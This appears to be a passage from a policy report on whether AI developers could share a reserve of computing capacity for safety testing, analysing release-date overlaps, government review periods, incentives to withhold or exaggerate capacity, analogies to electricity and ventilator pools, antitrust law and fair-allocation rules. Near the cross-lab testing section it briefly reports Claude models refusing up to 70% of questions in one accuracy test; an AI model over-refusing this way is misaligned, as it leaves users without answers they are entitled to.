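Judging by release dates, testing periods in 2025 overlapped about as often as chance would predict, so a shared reserve could have covered them with noticeably less capacity than separate reserves. But in April 2026, six large developers released models within 17 days, and a shared reserve would have needed almost as much capacity as separate ones. We use release dates as an imperfect stand-in for testing demand because developers do not publish their testing schedules.

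### Flagship releases in 2025

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) compiles a calendar of major model releases to study how share prices react to them. The table below shows its 2025 entries for seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Dates missing from the calendar come from Epoch AI. The table also includes xAI's Grok 4.1, whose date comes from an anonymous timeline, *The 18 Months That Rewrote AI*.

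| Month | Releases, with day of the month | Number |
|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek-R1 (20) | 1 |
| February | Grok 3 (17), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24), GPT-4.5 (27) | 3 |
| March | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25) | 1 |
| April | Llama 4 (5), GPT-4.1 (14), o3 and o4-mini (16) | 3 |
| May | Claude 4 (22) | 1 |
| June | None | 0 |
| July | Grok 4 (9), Kimi K2 (11) | 2 |
| August | GPT-5 (7), DeepSeek-V3.1 (21) | 2 |
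| September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29) | 1 |
| October | None | 0 |
| November | GPT-5.1 (12), Grok 4.1 (17), Gemini 3 Pro (18), Claude Opus 4.5 (24) | 4 |
| December | DeepSeek-V3.2 (1), GPT-5.2 (11) | 2 |

The end of the year looks crowded with releases. xAI, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek each released a flagship model between 17 November and 11 December.

A simple test for clustering compares the variance of the monthly counts with their mean. The two are about equal if releases happen at random, and clustering makes the variance larger. In 2025 the mean was 1.7 releases a month and the variance was 1.5, so the monthly counts show no clustering. But the test is weak, because with only 12 months of data the variance would have to reach about 1.8 times the mean before chance became an unlikely explanation.

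Monthly counts can also hide a cluster that crosses from one month into the next. Six of the 20 releases came in the 30 days from 12 November to 11 December 2025. But if 20 releases fell at random over a year, there would be about a 20% chance that some 30-day period contained at least six of them. This cluster is therefore weak evidence that developers' schedules are linked.

### Counting overlapping campaigns

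The size of a pool depends on how many test campaigns run at once. Suppose each campaign runs for the 30 days before a release and needs one slot of capacity.

As a baseline, suppose that seven developers release 24 models a year between them, spread evenly and with independent timing. That was the number of flagship releases by the same seven developers in 2025, according to Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, which uses a broader definition than the table. The number of campaigns under way then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. If the average number is μ, the chance of exactly *k* at once is:

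e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

For the pool, μ is 24 × 30/365, or 1.97. More than five campaigns overlap 1.6% of the time, and more than six overlap 0.4% of the time, so the pool needs six slots to meet a 1% standard. For a single developer, μ is 0.28. A developer has more than one campaign under way 3.3% of the time and more than two 0.3% of the time, so each needs two slots, and separate reserves need 14 slots in total.

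The next table repeats the count with the actual dates. Its last row adds four updates that Epoch AI also lists (o3-mini, a May version of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking), for a total of 24.

| Release dates | Pooled slots | Separate slots | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 24 releases | 6 | 14 | 57% |
| Actual, 20 releases | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| Actual, 24 releases | 6 | 8 | 25% |

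The random model predicts the size of the pool well, giving five slots for 20 releases, the same as the actual dates. But it overstates what separate reserves need, because it assumes that a developer's own campaigns overlap by chance. Developers usually leave more than a month between flagships. In 2025 only OpenAI had a long overlap, because it released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart. This spacing accounts for most of the gap between the 57% saving and the 25% to 38% savings, rather than different developers releasing models together.

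One year of dates can miss rare events. If a common shock occurs in 2% of weeks, as in the earlier example, about a third of years will have none. The count also treats all campaigns as the same size, although one large campaign could need more chips than several small ones.

The 30-day window may also cover the wrong dates. Evertune, a company that tracks AI releases, records that Google gave its newest frontier model to vetted cybersecurity defenders on 30 September 2026 and released it more widely on 13 October. If Google finished its tests before the defenders received the model, counting back from the October release would place the main testing period almost two weeks too late.

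### A faster pace in 2026

Segreto counts 23 flagship releases in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. The count may be slightly low. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark as an April 2026 release.

Some releases came very close together. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other, and Epoch AI dates both to 5 February. Two months later, six of the seven developers released models in 17 days:

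| Date in April 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Meta | Muse Spark |
| 16 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 17 | xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta |
| 20 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 |
| 23 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
| 24 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

With 30-day windows, all six campaigns would have been running from 25 March to 7 April. Anthropic also gave a more powerful model to about 40 partner organisations on 7 April, according to Evertune. That makes seven campaigns at once for almost two weeks. Separate reserves would have needed eight slots in that period, two for Anthropic and one for each other developer, so a pool could have saved only Google's slot. Google released a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 4, on 2 April. If that model also needed a full campaign, Google's slot would have been in use for part of that period too.

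At the release pace of early 2026, a pool would need nine slots to meet the 1% standard under the random model. Seven campaigns at once is therefore not surprising, and it does not prove that the six developers coordinated or reacted to one another. More frequent releases fill the gaps between campaigns and leave less idle capacity to share, even when the timing is random.

The pace stayed high for the rest of the year. Sankrityayan (2026), in *July 2026 AI Releases*, calls July the busiest month so far, with flagship or near-flagship models from four major laboratories and first models from two newcomers. Evertune shows Anthropic and OpenAI both releasing models on 22 September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then released models on consecutive days from 28 to 30 September.

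### Why releases might coincide

Developers may release models in response to a rival's launch. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) says that Google's Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of announcements, first Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. The order fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic could have planned its release date long before.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That is too short a time to build a flagship model, so if Anthropic was responding to Google, its model must have been almost ready. Anthropic may have finished testing and been waiting for a good moment to launch, in which case testing overlapped less than the release dates suggest. Or it may have squeezed its remaining tests into a few days, which would have raised its need for capacity just as other developers were preparing their own releases.

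Developers may also time their releases for the same occasion. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese releases around Lunar New Year 2026, when people in China spend more time online, and argues that each laboratory expects its competitors to choose the same weeks. The paper calls these waves periodic, but the practice it describes dates only from DeepSeek's success in early 2025, too recently to establish a yearly pattern.

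New hardware could have a similar effect. If several developers receive a new generation of chips in the same few months, they might finish training larger models at about the same time. This is a conjecture, and the release dates are not enough to test it because they do not show which chips each developer used.

### The government's 30-day access period

Government reviews could turn a flexible testing schedule into a fixed one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other "trusted partners". The order rules out using this process as a mandatory licence.

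It applies only to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that this designation determines which models participating developers are asked to share.

Without such a review, a developer can run some of its tests whenever chips are free. The review requires it to keep a nearly finished model available to government testers in the weeks before a planned launch, and probably to provide chips to run it. Two developers that plan launches less than 30 days apart could then need this capacity at the same time.

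An earlier draft of the order allowed an access period of up to 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing the cut to 30 days as a victory for the industry. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The 2025 release dates show how much the length of a testing campaign matters. The 90-day count includes campaigns for early 2026 models on the same calendar.

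| Days of testing before each release | Pooled slots | Separate slots | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 8 | 63% |
| 30 | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| 90 | 8 | 10 | 20% |

Shorter testing periods overlap less, so pooling saves a larger share of capacity. But if testers have to do the same work in less time, each slot needs more chips, which raises the total capacity needed even with pooling. Three 14-day slots then need as many chips as 6.4 slots of 30 days, while eight 90-day slots need only as many as 2.7.

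The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the 30-day review could be too short to identify risks, and that developers can decline to take part. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres outside the agencies making the decisions to assess the models, and acknowledges that this would add time.

Government testers already resemble a shared reserve, because the same agencies examine models from several developers. If only the five American developers in the 2025 list had taken part, with 30 days of testing for each model, the government would have needed four testing slots, instead of the six needed with separate capacity for each company.

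### Common deadlines in the White House accord

A shared deadline can synchronise demand even when release dates differ. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
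|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The White House published the dates on 3 December, so all six companies had four weeks to find an auditor. The first shortage may therefore be of qualified auditors, since signing a contract requires no computing. Demand for computing could follow in January if the companies test their controls before the second deadline.

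The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so the audits can be spread out. Suppose each audit needs one slot for four weeks. If all six start on 1 January, they need six slots, and pooling saves nothing. If they run two at a time, two slots are enough to finish all six in 12 weeks. That would not be possible if every audit had to finish by the end of January.

### What could spread testing over the year

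Frequent releases make each developer's demand for testing steadier. Segreto calculates that Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. If Anthropic ran a 30-day testing campaign before each release, it would now be testing almost constantly. If all seven developers tested that often, a shared reserve and separate reserves would both need about seven slots.

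However, campaigns may become shorter. Segreto attributes part of the acceleration to developers releasing small updates instead of saving every improvement for a yearly flagship. If a small update needs only a week of testing, a monthly schedule leaves three weeks when other developers could use the capacity.

Testing snapshots of a model during training also spreads out the work, but it lowers the peak only for tests that developers do not have to repeat on the finished model.

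A pool could also schedule campaigns to avoid overlaps. If some of the 2025 campaigns could have started up to 18 days earlier, three slots instead of five would have covered all 20 releases. Separate reserves with the same flexibility would still have needed eight slots, because OpenAI's two April models were too close together. But starting early means testing a less finished model or holding back a finished one. Developers would also have to reveal their planned release dates, which they may want to hide from rivals.

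### Routine and emergency testing

Developers also need emergency testing when a new attack or an incident raises doubts about the safety of models already in use. Release dates don't predict when this will happen. Developers can plan routine campaigns months ahead, but an emergency can come at any time, including when every testing slot is taken.

Pooling is most useful when an emergency affects only one company, because the other members do not need the capacity. For example, Evertune reports that Anthropic shut off two models for all users on 12 June 2026 to comply with a US export control directive, and restored one of them to approved organisations on 1 July. If restoring a model required five slot-weeks of new tests, a developer with one slot would need five weeks. A pool with five free slots could finish in one week if the tests could run in parallel.

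An attack that works on most models makes developers need testing capacity at the same time. Suppose seven developers each have two models in use, and each model needs one slot for a week of retesting. A developer with its own slot would finish in two weeks. A shared pool of five slots would take three weeks to run all 14 retests, even if it stopped all routine work. To finish within one week, the developers would need 14 slots whether they shared them or not.

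Incident reporting could make developers need testing capacity at the same time more often. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told laboratories to report incidents. If one company's report reveals a weakness that others might share, they may all want to check their models in the same week. That would be good for safety, since they would find the problem sooner, but one company's incident would then increase demand for testing from several companies at once.

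Pausing routine campaigns can free capacity for an emergency without adding chips. In early November 2025, a five-slot pool would have been running five campaigns, so a week of emergency retesting could have delayed five releases. Developers with separate reserves would have faced similar delays, but each could have decided whether to postpone its own launch.

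## Would developers hold back capacity, models or information?

AI developers would have reasons to hold back from a shared testing reserve, but nobody has observed whether they would. The evidence comes from simple games, pools in other fields, and the limited ways developers already let outsiders test their models.

### Four ways to weaken a pool

A member can contribute too little capacity, refuse to release it when others need it, exaggerate its own needs, or withhold its models and release plans. The earlier on-off example shows how much damage each of these actions can do. Five developers each need 100 units in 20% of weeks, independently of one another, so separate reserves total 500 units. A pool of 300 units, 60 from each member, meets the 1% standard.

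| What members do | Capacity needed for the 1% standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 300 units | Short in 0.7% of weeks |
| Each contributes 40 units instead of 60 | 300 units, but the pool has only 200 | Short in 5.8% of weeks |
| One never lends its share | 375 units | Short in 2.7% of weeks if the pool stays at 300 |
| Each claims to need 200 units in a busy week | 300 units, but planners build 600 | At least half the pool idle in 99.3% of weeks |
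| One tests only on its own machines | 400 units, including its own 100 | The pool's average use falls from 100 units to 80 |

The pool needs extra capacity to cover refusals. If one member keeps its 60 units whenever it isn't testing, the other four have 240 units, too few for three campaigns at once. To meet the standard, every member would have to pledge 75 units, and the saving compared with separate reserves would fall from 200 units to 125.

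Developers can do more harm by exaggerating than by refusing to share, because planners who believed the inflated claims in the table would build a shared reserve larger than the separate reserves it replaced.

A developer that keeps its model out of the pool needs its own 100 units. The other four still need 300, because three of them test at the same time in more than 1% of weeks. Secret release plans make scheduling harder, because an operator can spread out campaigns only if it knows the dates in advance.

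### Paying for capacity that others will use

Suppose a unit of capacity costs its contributor 1 and is worth 3 in total to the five members, who share the benefit equally. The group gains a net 2 from each unit, but the contributor gets back only 0.6 and so loses 0.4. Each member therefore does better by holding back, whatever the others do.

If all five members contribute one unit, each receives 3 and gains 2 after subtracting its contribution. If one holds back, the four contributed units are worth 12 in total, or 2.4 to each member. The member that held back gains the full 2.4, while the others gain 1.4 each. If all five hold back for this reason, none of them gains anything.

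Real pools might not collapse so completely, because the first units in a pool are usually worth more than the last. A unit worth 6 to the group, for example, would return 1.2 to its contributor. Members might then build a pool much smaller than the best size.

A member that expects to use more than a third of the pool would also contribute without any rules, because it would get back more than 1 for each unit it contributes. That might describe one large developer among several small ones. But a large developer that can borrow chips from its own training runs has little use for a pool, so it may have less reason to contribute than the other members, even though it has the most capacity to lend.

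### Asking for too much

Suppose two developers each need 200 units and share a pool of 300 in proportion to what they claim to need. If both are honest, each gets 150. If one claims 400 and the other claims 200, the first gets two thirds of the pool, or 200 units, and the second gets 100.

The rival can respond by claiming 400 as well. Each then gets 150 again, as with honest claims, but the operator sees a total need of 800 units instead of 400. If the operator expands the pool to match, half the capacity will be unnecessary.

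Exaggeration can also waste capacity during a shortage. Suppose the developer that claims 400 units really needs only 100. The 300 units available would have exactly met both developers' needs if their claims had been honest. Instead, the developer that exaggerates receives 200 units and leaves 100 idle, while its rival gets half of what it needs.

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) called this behaviour the rationing game. Retailers that expect a shortage order more than they want, then cancel the excess once supplies recover, so the manufacturer never learns how much customers needed. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) showed that many rules for dividing scarce supplies encourage retailers to inflate their orders. Other rules make honest orders the best choice, but none of them maximises the retailers' total profit.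 A pool that adopts a rule to encourage honest requests can therefore lose some efficiency.

Members have a reason to inflate their claims only when they expect a shortage. If the pool nearly always has enough capacity, an inflated claim brings no benefit, though it may still mislead anyone planning an expansion.

### When sharing suits every member

Other research is more encouraging. *Cores of Inventory Centralization Games* (Hartman, Dror and Shaked, 2000) studies stores that share one stock. It shows that for several types of demand, including normally distributed demand, the stores can divide the cost so that no subgroup would pay less by leaving and keeping its own stock. *The Newsvendor Game Has a Nonempty Core* (Müller, Scarsini and Shaked, 2002) proves that such a division exists for any pattern of demand, even if demand is correlated across stores, as long as the stores face the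 same costs for having too much or too little stock.

The earlier example with five equal developers and independent, normal demand shows why leaving is unattractive:

| Size of the group | Headroom needed per member |
|---|---|
| 1 | 140 units |
| 2 | 99 units |
| 3 | 81 units |
| 4 | 70 units |
| 5 | 62 units |

If all five divide the headroom equally, each pays for 62 units, less than it would pay in any smaller group.

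Equal shares do not work for members of very different sizes. In the example with one large developer and four small ones, the whole pool needs 520 units of headroom, so an equal share would be 104 units. A small developer needs only 47 on its own and would leave. If the large developer contributes 500 units and each small one contributes 5, everybody gains, because the large one would need 512 alone and the small ones would need 23 each if they formed their own pool.

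### What rivalry changes

These results assume that members care only about their own costs, that everyone knows the pattern of demand, and that members can make binding agreements and pay one another. Rivalry between developers most directly undermines the first assumption, because a delay to one developer's launch can benefit another.

Suppose a developer could lend a rival a unit of capacity that is worth 3 to the rival, and would lose 1 from delayed work by doing so. Any price between 1 and 3 would leave both better off. But if helping the rival launch sooner also loses the lender 2.5 in customers, the lender needs at least 3.5, which is more than the rival would pay. No way of dividing the costs would leave both companies better off, because together they lose more than they gain. The public might still gain if the extra testing prevented harm.

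Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers one way to quantify the advantage of being early. In the model, laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Three evenly matched laboratories would each have a 33.3% chance of winning, and delaying one by a month would raise the chance for each of the other two to 34.2%.

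If the prize were worth $100 billion, that gain of 0.8 percentage points would be worth about $800 million to each of the other two laboratories. Renting 10,000 H100 chips for a month at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $18 million. In this invented case, the competitive value of withholding the chips could far exceed their rental cost, provided that withholding them delayed the rival by a month.

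Gan inferred the value of a head start in the market rather than measuring it. The model assumes that competing laboratories put half their computing into capability research, and Gan calculated how valuable a head start must be to make them do so.

In the same model, each developer also has a reason to help its rivals, because a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the future value of all of them. Which motive is stronger probably depends on what a rival does when it runs short of testing capacity. If the rival postpones its launch, the other developers gain time, but if it launches anyway with less testing, they gain no time and face more danger. Developers would therefore be most tempted to withhold capacity from their most careful competitors, though this is an inference from the model's assumptions and not one of Gan's results.

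Rivalry also reduces the incentive to contribute. In the earlier example, each unit gave its contributor 0.6 and the other four members a combined 2.4. If the contributor loses 0.1 in business for every 1 its rivals gain, its return falls from 0.6 to 0.36.

### A pool of electricity companies

Electricity companies in the western United States and Canada began planning the Western Resource Adequacy Program (WRAP) in 2019 to share spare capacity. Before each summer and winter, members must show that they have enough generating capacity for their expected peak plus a reserve margin. During the season, an operator tells members with a surplus to hold it back for those that are short, and may charge members that fail to deliver (Pappas, Fazio and colleagues, 2023, *The Western Resource Adequacy Program*).

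Many power companies had planned to cover shortages by buying from others. Ming, Olson and colleagues (2019) warned in *Resource Adequacy in the Pacific Northwest* that several buyers might be counting on the same surplus. AI developers could make the same mistake without dishonesty if each planned to rent the same cloud company's spare chips before a release.

The designers expected members to need less reserve capacity together than alone. Northwest Power Pool's *NWPP Resource Adequacy Program* (2021) includes a trial calculation of the members' peaks:

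| Season | Sum of members' separate peaks | Highest combined demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 66,286 MW | 63,744 MW | 3.8% |
| Winter | 65,316 MW | 63,000 MW | 3.5% |

These differences are small because the same weather tends to raise demand across the region. They exclude the additional saving from power stations breaking down at different times. The designers called the results approximate because they had not checked the data members supplied and had ignored limits on the power lines.

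Members can safely hold less capacity only if the others share theirs when it is needed. Western Power Pool's *WRAP Design Document* (2023) makes sharing during periods of stress a condition of the saving. Edmonds and Sexton (2022), in *Western Resource Adequacy Program*, say that the binding duty to help is part of what allows the programme to lower its capacity requirements. Under an earlier plan, Northwest Power Pool's *Resource Adequacy Program* (2020), the requirements would assume access to pooled capacity from the start, even though the formal sharing system would come last. The plan said members might need a less formal way to share in the meantime.

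Pappas and colleagues worried that if members doubted they could get capacity from one another, each might buy enough for itself and the region would end up with too much. In the on-off example, developers that kept their full separate reserves and also paid for a pool would hold 800 units instead of 500.

WRAP's rules also show how information could affect sharing. In simplified form, the operator calculates a member's surplus as:

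(expected peak + reserve margin − unexpected outages) − (latest demand forecast + allowance for error)

Suppose a member has an expected peak of 1,000 MW, a margin of 150, outages of 50, a latest forecast of 900 and an allowance of 50. Its surplus is 150 MW. If it raised its forecast by 100 MW, its apparent surplus would fall to 50 MW, and it would have to hold back less for others. Members supply much of the data for this calculation, so they could understate their surplus in this way. This is an inference from the formula, not a report of anything a member has done.

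### Members that left before the rules became binding

The 2021 plan was for WRAP to be fully working by 2024. The first binding season is now winter 2027/28, and members that wanted to opt out had to give notice by 31 October 2025. *WPP Notice to WRAP Resource Adequacy Participants Committee* (Sexton, 2025) reports that 16 members stayed and six gave notice to leave. The remaining members had more than 58,000 MW of peak demand.

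PacifiCorp, one of the six, had first asked for at least another year to decide. In the company's *Request to Defer WRAP Financially Binding Participation Decision* (2025), chief executive Cindy Crane argued that the programme was still revising its regional boundaries, its reserve margins and its charges for members with too little capacity. Drummond (2025), chair of the Western Power Pool board, replied that a delay would undermine confidence and that the full benefits would come only with binding operations.

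Among the other departing members, Portland General Electric said it was uncertain about the programme's design, technical readiness and fit with changing electricity markets (Pope, 2025, *Notice of PGE Withdrawal from the Western Resource Adequacy Program*). *Notice of Withdrawal from the Western Resource Adequacy Program (WRAP)* (Holland, 2025) gives no reason for NV Energy's decision. Calpine Energy Solutions had told Oregon's regulator the year before that it was increasingly concerned about the penalties.

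Some members may also have lacked capacity. Sexton warned before the deadline that several members could struggle to meet the requirements and might leave, according to a Western Interstate Energy Board meeting summary (2025). If members left for this reason, the pool lost some of those most likely to need help, along with any capacity they could have supplied.

*Comparative Impacts on Planning Reserve Margin (PRM) of Alternative Regional Resource Adequacy* (Tsoukalis, Van Horn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one group of western utilities would need lower reserve margins in a pool of its own. It found similar margins in summer and lower ones in winter. This resembles the comparison for subgroups in the cooperative games, and the winter result suggests that a breakaway pool could be attractive. But the theory shows only that some stable division of costs exists, and WRAP sets its requirements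 by region instead of negotiating such a division. The study does not show that the difference in margins caused anyone to leave.

The same obligations can attract members. The Bonneville Power Administration (2025), a federal agency that stayed, emphasised the help members can get and the consequences for those that don't meet the requirements. Western Power Pool's *Western Resource Adequacy Program Expedited Proposal* (2026) would add a Rockies region, with new members that have more than 7,500 MW of peak demand.

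The withdrawals show that companies may support a pool while its rules are advisory and reconsider once failure costs money. They are not evidence that members refuse to deliver, because the binding seasons have not begun. The departing companies had to keep meeting their obligations for a two-year notice period and could change their minds until 15 September 2026.

### Ventilators in 2020

US states shared ventilators under much greater pressure during the first wave of COVID-19. In early April 2020, New York faced a surge while several western states expected to have ventilators to spare. California lent 500 to the national stockpile for use elsewhere, Oregon sent 140 to New York, and Washington returned more than 400 that it had received from the stockpile. Later that month, as its surge eased, New York sent 100 to Michigan and 50 to Maryland.

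These states arranged the loans during the crisis and had not agreed on a target for how many fewer ventilators they would need by sharing. The loans therefore show that owners may lend scarce equipment voluntarily, but not that states could safely have bought fewer ventilators beforehand and relied on borrowing.

Sharing was more contentious inside New York. When Governor Andrew Cuomo announced that the state would move unused ventilators to hospitals running short, politicians in the north and west of the state objected that their own patients might soon need them. Nobody could tell from an idle ventilator alone whether a hospital was withholding it selfishly or keeping it for a surge of its own.

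Exaggeration was just as hard to identify. Cuomo said that New York might need 30,000 more ventilators, and President Trump publicly doubted it. The state never came close to using that many, but that doesn't show that Cuomo inflated the request, because early forecasts of the epidemic were highly uncertain and the lockdown slowed its spread. An AI developer that asked for more testing capacity than it eventually used could also have made an honest mistake.

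The states were also not commercial competitors. Oregon gained nothing from a shortage in New York, so its generosity is weak evidence of how an AI company would treat a rival.

### What AI developers have done so far

Felstead treats competitive pressure as a collective action problem, in which laboratories would all be better off cooperating on safety but each fears falling behind. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values and is close to building human-level AI first. But as described earlier, OpenAI reportedly failed to give its own safety team the computing power it had pledged. Companies in a pool would have to deliver capacity to competitors, and that promise may be even harder to keep.

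Competition law gives developers another reason to withhold information. Felstead warns that competition authorities could object if rivals exchange commercially sensitive information or agree to limit their output. A shared calendar of planned releases might raise both concerns. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. A developer that hid its release dates from a pool might therefore be following legal advice rather than seeking an advantage.

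Companies already share some safety information through a voluntary arrangement in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead found very few public details about how the arrangement works, so outsiders cannot judge how much the members disclose.

The White House accord of September 2026 adds regular meetings on safety standards. According to Gan, it sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. None of its four layers of controls involves lending testing capacity to a rival.

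Outside testers' experience is consistent with withholding but does not prove it. Lawrence Chan told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily. A company could impose the same limits because it lacks chips, worries about theft or finished its model late. To tell these reasons apart, an observer would need to know how much capacity the company had free when it turned down a request.

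Developers might also hand over their models late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal tests, long before its public release. If developers handed over their models only just before launch, a shared reserve could sit idle for much of that earlier period.

Developers have been more open with the US testing centre at NIST and have given it unreleased models. This suggests that some of their reluctance would be about who runs a pool, not only about letting outsiders test a model early.

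In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, the clearest example of direct cooperation between rivals. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to allow the tests and published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

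The exercise shows that competitors can give each other special access for safety work and publish unflattering results. But a shared reserve would require much more of them. All the models tested were already on the market, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased product or postpone a launch. Each company also learned about a competitor's weaknesses, which gave it a commercial reason to take part.

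In late July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken Claude's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. It was evidently willing to treat safety testing differently from ordinary dealings with a rival, but it alone decided what OpenAI could use.

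## What rules could keep a shared reserve available and honest?

A shared reserve needs rules that reward honest claims and make members deliver the chips they promise. Computer scientists' rules for dividing capacity work well when each user only wants more for itself. They work less well when a member benefits from a rival having to wait, which is a reason to let someone other than the developers hold the shared chips.

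### What competition law allows

Felstead expects shared computing to make safety tests faster and more intensive, support smaller laboratories, and protect safety work when computing power is scarce. Felstead does not claim that sharing would reduce the total capacity needed.

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably pass that test, but that fear of a costly case could still deter companies.

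Lending chips does not limit anyone's output, but scheduling tests requires knowing members' release dates, which are legally risky for them to exchange, as described earlier. If members also promised not to release a model until the pool had tested it, launches would be delayed whenever the pool was full, much as they would be under an agreement to limit output. An independent operator could reduce both risks by collecting dates in confidence, telling each member only its own slot, and leaving members free to test elsewhere. With only a few members, though, one whose request was refused would still have reason to suspect that rivals were preparing launches.

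Felstead discusses four kinds of legal protection:

| Protection | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason and can cap damages at the actual loss instead of triple | Excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products |
| New exemption modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law | Makes it lawful to exchange information or assistance to reduce AI risks | Needs an act of Congress |
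| New guidelines from the competition agencies | Tell companies which safety work the agencies accept | Private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Review letter from the Department of Justice | States whether the department intends to sue | The department can change its mind |

The first of these laws covers joint testing and the facilities for it, so a pool with a written contract could probably use the law without any change. The exemption might also cover lent chips if courts counted them as "assistance".

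Much of the recent debate concerns agreements to slow AI development, which are legally riskier than shared testing. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports one attempt to change the law in September. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already legally do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

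Hovenkamp (2026) explains in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that courts tolerate genuine standard-setting bodies but not unjustified exclusion. In one case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a vote to keep plastic conduit out of a building code. A pool whose membership rules gave founders priority over newcomers could face a similar complaint.

### Dividing the pool in a busy week

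Suppose developers A, B and C each put 100 chips into a pool. One week A needs 40, B needs 120 and C needs 200, so they need 360 chips in total but have 300. Assume that a testing campaign that gets three quarters of the chips it needs completes three quarters of its tests.

| Rule | Chips for A, B and C | Does exaggeration pay? | Can a member do worse than with its own share? |
|---|---|---|---|
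| Equal shares | 100, 100, 100 | No | No |
| Shares proportional to claims | 33, 100, 167 | Yes | Yes |
| Max-min fairness | 40, 120, 140 | No | No |
| Dominant resource fairness, with servers also scarce | 30, 120, 150 | No | No |
| Credits, first week | 40, 120, 140 | No | Only if the rule guarantees less than the full share |

Equal shares reproduce separate reserves. A leaves 60 chips idle while C lacks 100.

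Proportional shares give each developer five sixths of its claim. A needs 40 chips, which its own 100 would have covered, but it gets only 33. If A exaggerates its need and claims 50, it gets all the chips it needs, and B's share falls to 97, less than B contributed.

Max-min fairness raises all members' allocations together and stops raising each one once that member's claim is met. A stops at 40 and B at 120, which leaves 140 for C. C would still get 140 if it claimed 1,000.

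Tests also need other equipment, such as servers to run sandboxes. Suppose each developer has also contributed 100 servers, and A needs 200, B needs 60 and C needs 100. The pool is now short of both chips and servers. Applying max-min fairness to each resource separately would let A and C each complete only 70% of their tests. A would have too few servers to use 12 of its chips, and C would have too few chips to use 30 of its servers.

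Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, solve this problem by looking at each member's dominant share, the largest fraction it takes of any one resource. For A that resource is servers, and for B and C it is chips. The rule works in three steps:

1. It raises all three dominant shares together until they reach 40%, when B has everything it needs.
2. It continues with A and C until they reach 50%, when the chips run out.
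3. A ends with 30 chips and 150 servers, and C with 150 chips and 75 servers, so each completes 75% of its tests.

On their own equipment, A and C would each complete half their tests, and B would complete 83%. If C falsely claimed to need 200 servers, the reserve would run out of servers when all three dominant shares reached 40%, and C would get 120 chips instead of 150. Ghodsi and colleagues prove that no member can gain by lying or do better with an equal split, assuming that each member needs its resources in fixed proportions.

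### Credits for lending

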